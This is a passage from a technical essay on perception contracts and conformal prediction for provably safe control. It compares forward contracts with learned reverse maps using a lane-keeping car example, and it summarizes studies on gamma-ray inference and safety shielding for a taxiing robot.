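
A reverse map trained on the first mix is right for more than 98 per cent of zero readings. But it is wrong every time the car is at 0.9 and the camera reads 0, which is when the car most needs a warning. A forward contract fitted to cover 95 per cent of the readings at each position includes the zero reading at both positions, whatever the mix, so the preimage of zero under the contract includes 0.9.

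Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025) measured the same effect in astronomy in *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*. They trained a model on simulated gamma rays from the Crab Nebula to infer a ray's energy and direction from the particles that reach the ground. The model's sets of possible values should have contained the truth 90 per cent of the time, but did so for 86 per cent of rays from the Crab Nebula, 81 per cent from a distant galaxy and 73 per cent from a hypothetical dark-matter source, which emits more of the high-energy rays that were rare in training.

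Their remedy uses labelled examples to set a separate cut-off for each possible true value. A value stays in the set if its score for the observed data is above its cut-off. This amounts to taking the preimage of a forward contract. The sets then reached 90 per cent for all three sources. The labelled examples can have any mix that covers the range, but they must come from the same physical process as the new data. The corrected sets are smallest on average when the training mix matches the targets.

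Miao and colleagues trained on drives from a safe controller, so states near the lane edge or close behind another car were probably rare. If so, the reverse map is least reliable in those states, where the correction matters most. Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by planning flight paths with varied positions and speeds.

### What each direction can prove

A controller can also allow only commands that are safe for every possible state, instead of acting on the riskiest one. For the one-number car whose camera errs by up to 0.2 + |d|, no contract was enough to prove that it stays in its lane. A reading of −0.2 can come from any offset in the lane, so the only safe command is not to steer. A reading of 0.5 means the car is between 0.15 and the left edge, so it can safely move right by up to 1.15 metres. A controller that follows this rule never leaves the lane, provided that the camera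 conforms.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule on a simulated taxiing task, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. A network returned sets of possible positions and headings, calibrated to contain the true position and heading with a chosen probability. At 95 per cent, the robot completed its run more often than with single estimates. At 99 per cent and above, it failed less often, but the sets were so large that often no command was safe for every state in them, and the robot got stuck.

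They also point out that the rule changes which states the robot visits, so their calibration guarantee holds only for the old mix of states. They propose collecting new data with the rule in place and recalibrating, but have not yet studied whether this works.

| | Forward contract | Preimage of a forward contract | Reverse map learned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs in operation | Nothing | The perceived value | The perceived value |
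| Training data | Any mix that covers every state well | Any mix that covers every state well | The mix of states met in service |
| Can support | A proof for the existing controller | A proof for a controller that acts on the whole set | A miss rate averaged over that mix |

If a conforming contract is also correct, the existing controller is already safe and needs no correction at runtime. The reverse map is useful when the perception module's errors are too large for it to conform to any correct contract. Using the map requires either a new controller or a layer between perception and the existing one.

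Both studies compute each set from a single reading, although combining successive readings could narrow it. With the 40-centimetre band, a reading of 0.5 metres means the car's true offset is between 0.1 and 0.9, and after the car steers right by 0.25, its offset must be between −0.15 and 0.65. If the next reading is 0.6, the offset is between 0.2 and 1, and only the range from 0.2 to 0.65 fits both readings. But if one reading breaks the contract, the true offset can fall outside the range and stay outside it in later steps, until no possible states remain and the error is revealed.
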